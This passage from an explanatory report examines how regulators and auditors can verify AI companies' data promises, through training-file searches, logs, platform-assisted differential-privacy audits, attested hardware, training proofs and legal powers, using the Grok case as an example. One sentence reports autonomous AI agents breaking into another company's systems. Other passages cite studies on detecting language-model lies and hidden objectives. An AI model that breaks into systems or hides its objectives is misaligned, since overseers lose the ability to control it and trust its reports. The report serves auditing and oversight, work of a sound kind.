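| Experiments with the platform's help | Whether information changes scores that users never see | A company that uses a different system for the test |
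| Court-ordered disclosure | What employees did and knew, from documents and sworn testimony | Matters outside the dispute |
| A regulator's inspection | Potentially all of the above | Whatever the regulator does not ask for |

Training files often record where each text came from, so searching them can often show whether a model learned Maria's words from her email or her blog, which no membership test can do. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the company may have summarized the email before training on it. The inspector also has to know that the deployed model was trained on these files.

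*Data-pipeline logs* record how data moves between a company's systems. They can reveal uses that leave almost no trace in an assistant's answers, such as training a spam filter or counting pregnancies for an advertiser. Logs of employees' access can show whether anyone read a conversation. Logs might also have shown whether Google or Watershed was responsible for the rehabilitation ads. But a company may delete its logs after a few months, and an engineer can copy a dataset to a machine that keeps no logs.

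Courts can force a company to open such records, though the process is slow and can go wrong. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers searched the training data on computers OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of their work, and that the recovered files had lost the names and folders needed to trace the articles. OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested. Inspection can also expose private messages to more people. A year later, a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

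Disclosure can also reveal uses that nobody outside had thought to test, as in the suit over links in private Facebook messages.

### Experiments with the platform's help

An auditor who watches ads from outside has to deal with rival bids and with differences in how people use the platform. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, propose to avoid both by testing the *relevance estimator*, the program that predicts how likely a user is to engage with an item. Its scores help decide which posts and ads each person sees. The audit has four steps:

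1. The auditor uploads an item, such as a job ad, and lists of users in each group to be compared.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for every user, keeping temporary factors such as the time of day constant.
3. The platform counts how many users in each group fall into each range of scores, adds random noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The noise protects the users, because a high score for an ad about disability insurance could reveal that someone is disabled. It provides *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's data can change the result. If D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ by one person, and M is the noisy procedure, then for any set S of possible results,

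P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. For an audit of bias in job ads, Imana and colleagues calculate that the noise raises the number of users needed about fourfold for typical settings, and never more than 6.34-fold.

The method was designed to detect bias between groups such as men and women, but an auditor could adapt it to test for the use of forbidden information. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and a random half receive an email like Maria's. The platform then scores a pram ad for all of them. If 120 of the 500 with the email get a high score, compared with 70 of the other 500, the email has affected the estimator, whether or not a bank outbids the pram maker. With ε = 0.5, the noise would typically change each count by about three people, too little to hide the gap.

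The weakness is that the platform runs the test on itself. Imana and colleagues assume that it uses the same algorithm as in its real service and reports the scores truthfully. They consider this reasonable if the law punishes cheating, and point out that companies also have reputations to protect. A platform could also make an honest mistake. Facebook once gave researchers faulty data through Social Science One, and the errors undermined the studies based on that data.

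### How much access does an auditor need?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and simulated a company that sometimes cheated by returning the answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The auditor used a neural network to tell the swapped answers from the honest ones.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), even with 1,400 queries to each classifier. Seeing the raw score behind each answer raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Access to the classifier's internal layers added about another 0.11, mostly from the layers nearest the output and the input. Even an auditor with this access therefore missed many of the swaps.

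More queries sometimes help an auditor more than deeper access does. Goyal and colleagues also had an auditor estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger auditing program reduced the error much more than access to internal layers did. A paired test also compares average outputs, so an auditor who has to choose may gain more from testing another thousand accounts than from inspecting the model's internals.

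Internal access helped more in detecting lies by language models. Detectors with access to one internal layer reached an average AUC of 0.92 after training on 100 replies, while detectors without internal access reached 0.90 after training on 3,000. But the AUC of detectors with full access and the most training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. An inspector therefore couldn't rely on such a detector to check an assistant's denial that it had read an email.

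These experiments did not measure the value of access to training data or logs, which matter most for a promise about data. Goyal and colleagues cite some evidence on this from an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not.

A company that grants access may restrict it heavily. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

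### Attested hardware

Some promises could be checked by machines instead of inspectors. With *attested hardware*, a chip produces signed evidence of which program a server is running. For a promise of zero data retention, this works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The customer's device sends a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash. The number prevents the server from reusing an old signature.
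4. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a published program.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only this program can read it.

Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software is listed in a public log, and outside researchers can examine that software for code that stores prompts. This provides evidence about retention that queries cannot.

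The slowdown is small. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues measured it at less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. It is harder to publish the software, have experts review it, and repeat the review after every update.

Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret from the company that owns the server. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a suspected company has. With a stolen key, the company could sign the hash of the approved program while running another.

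Even a chip that works correctly can attest only to its own server. If Tom's AI agent sends Maria's email to an attested server, the agent's maker may already have saved a copy on an unattested one.

### Proofs of training data

A company could also try to prove which data produced a model, using a method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out in 2023. The company first fixes its data, their order and the random numbers used in training, and publishes a hash of this record. During training, it saves the model's weights at regular intervals. Afterwards, a verifier repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals, using the declared data, and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. The verifier also tests whether each saved version predicts the most recent declared data unusually well, because a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen.

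The published hash makes it much harder to forge a proof of repudiation after training, but checking every interval would cost as much as training the model again. Suppose the verifier instead repeats 30 of 1,000 intervals. For a training run that cost $100 million, this would cost about $3 million. If the company secretly added private messages in 100 intervals, the verifier would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance would be only 3% if the company added them in a single interval.

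Even if the verifier picks the right interval, it may miss a few private emails among millions of documents. Two runs on the same data can differ slightly because of how chips round numbers, so the verifier has to allow a margin of error, and the emails might change the weights by less than that margin.

The verifier also has to see the data, which may be confidential. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by letting the company prove that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, did this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

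All these proofs concern what the company declared. They can show that a certain dataset produced a certain model, and a search of that dataset may show that Maria's email is not in it, but someone could still have used her email to write one of the declared documents, to train a second model or to choose ads.

### Legal powers in late 2026

The EU's data protection authorities have the broadest inspection powers. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can demand information from a company, audit it, and get access to its premises, its equipment and the personal data it holds. They can also order the company to stop using data or to erase it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

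Authorities don't always use these powers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has promised to ensure that companies uphold the commitments of December 2026, but has not said how it will check. Regulators elsewhere also often start by asking questions. In Switzerland, which is outside the EU, the data protection commissioner's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (FDPIC, 2025) describes an informal inquiry into the training of Grok, the AI model on the social network X. The commissioner looked at how openly the company had informed users and how they could opt out.

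Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act for non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which can include risks to the protection of personal data. A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. This route suits a study of how a platform uses messages across many accounts, but not a complaint about one person's email. It doesn't cover AI companies whose services the European Commission has not designated as very large.

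In the United States, a broken privacy promise can count as a deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC can demand internal documents, and it has acted against companies, including Facebook, over their use of phone numbers that people gave for security. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete models trained on users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about face recognition and the deletion of their pictures. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement alone, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an FTC order.

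A company might avoid an outright lie by rewriting its promise. The complaint against LinkedIn quotes a February 2024 FTC warning that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices and announce this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive" change to its terms. Users can also sue. In September 2025 a jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data from people's apps after they had turned off a tracking setting.

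### Who checked X's undertaking?

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court for an urgent order against X, the first time it had used this power. *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) reports that X then agreed to suspend training Grok on personal data in European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X made this commitment permanent on 4 September.

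According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), X undertook to delete the data, and its lawyer told the court that it had already done so. The regulator agreed to end the case without a further order. Neither the article nor the regulator's announcement mentioned an inspector checking the deletion. The regulator may have checked in private, but the only public evidence of the deletion is the lawyer's statement.

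Deleting the posts would also not undo what a model had already learned from them. The judge had remarked in August that X was using the collected data to train Grok, and the Data Protection Commission (2024) included the remark in its September announcement. The law firm RPC points out in *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* that X did not have to delete the model, and that the regulator did not comment on what Grok had already learned. The privacy group noyb asked how X could separate European data from the rest, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch 'illegal' AI training plan*.

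To check the undertaking properly, an inspector would need the training logs for every later version of Grok and a list of every copy of the posts. The inspector would also have to find out whether X built any later version from the weights or answers of a model trained on the posts, since the posts could influence that version indirectly.

The Data Protection Commission (2025) returned to the subject in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The regulator did not mention the undertaking in its announcement. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training on information about other people that X's AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

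### Why outside tests are still useful

Imana and colleagues mention Volkswagen as a company that paid heavily for breaking emissions rules. The case also shows why official tests need an independent check. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and their 2014 results led regulators to investigate.

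An auditor of an AI system can similarly send the same questions through the company's official audit interface and through ordinary accounts, then compare the answers with a permutation test. If the settings and account histories were the same, a clear difference would suggest that the company had given the auditor a special version. This could expose cheating that Goyal and colleagues' auditor could not detect from yes-or-no answers, because that auditor had only one source of answers.

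Outsiders can also check what companies disclose by law. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues studied 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations that Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X had shown to users in Germany. They compared a sample with the public ad repositories that the Digital Services Act requires. Google's repository lacked 46.5% of the targeting details shown to users, and X's lacked 28.9%. The repositories also attributed all targeting to advertisers, although experiments showed that the platforms had added some of it. An inspector who relied on these records could therefore blame an advertiser for the platform's targeting.

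An outside test can give a regulator grounds to investigate and can make the inspection much easier. Suppose the auditor who planted the packing lists gives them to the regulator in confidence. The regulator can then search the company's original training files for them without telling the company which texts to remove. Fifty items can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, so a single complete list in the planted order could not be there by chance. The search would succeed even if a filter had reduced 200 copies of the list to one, which the model might not have retained.
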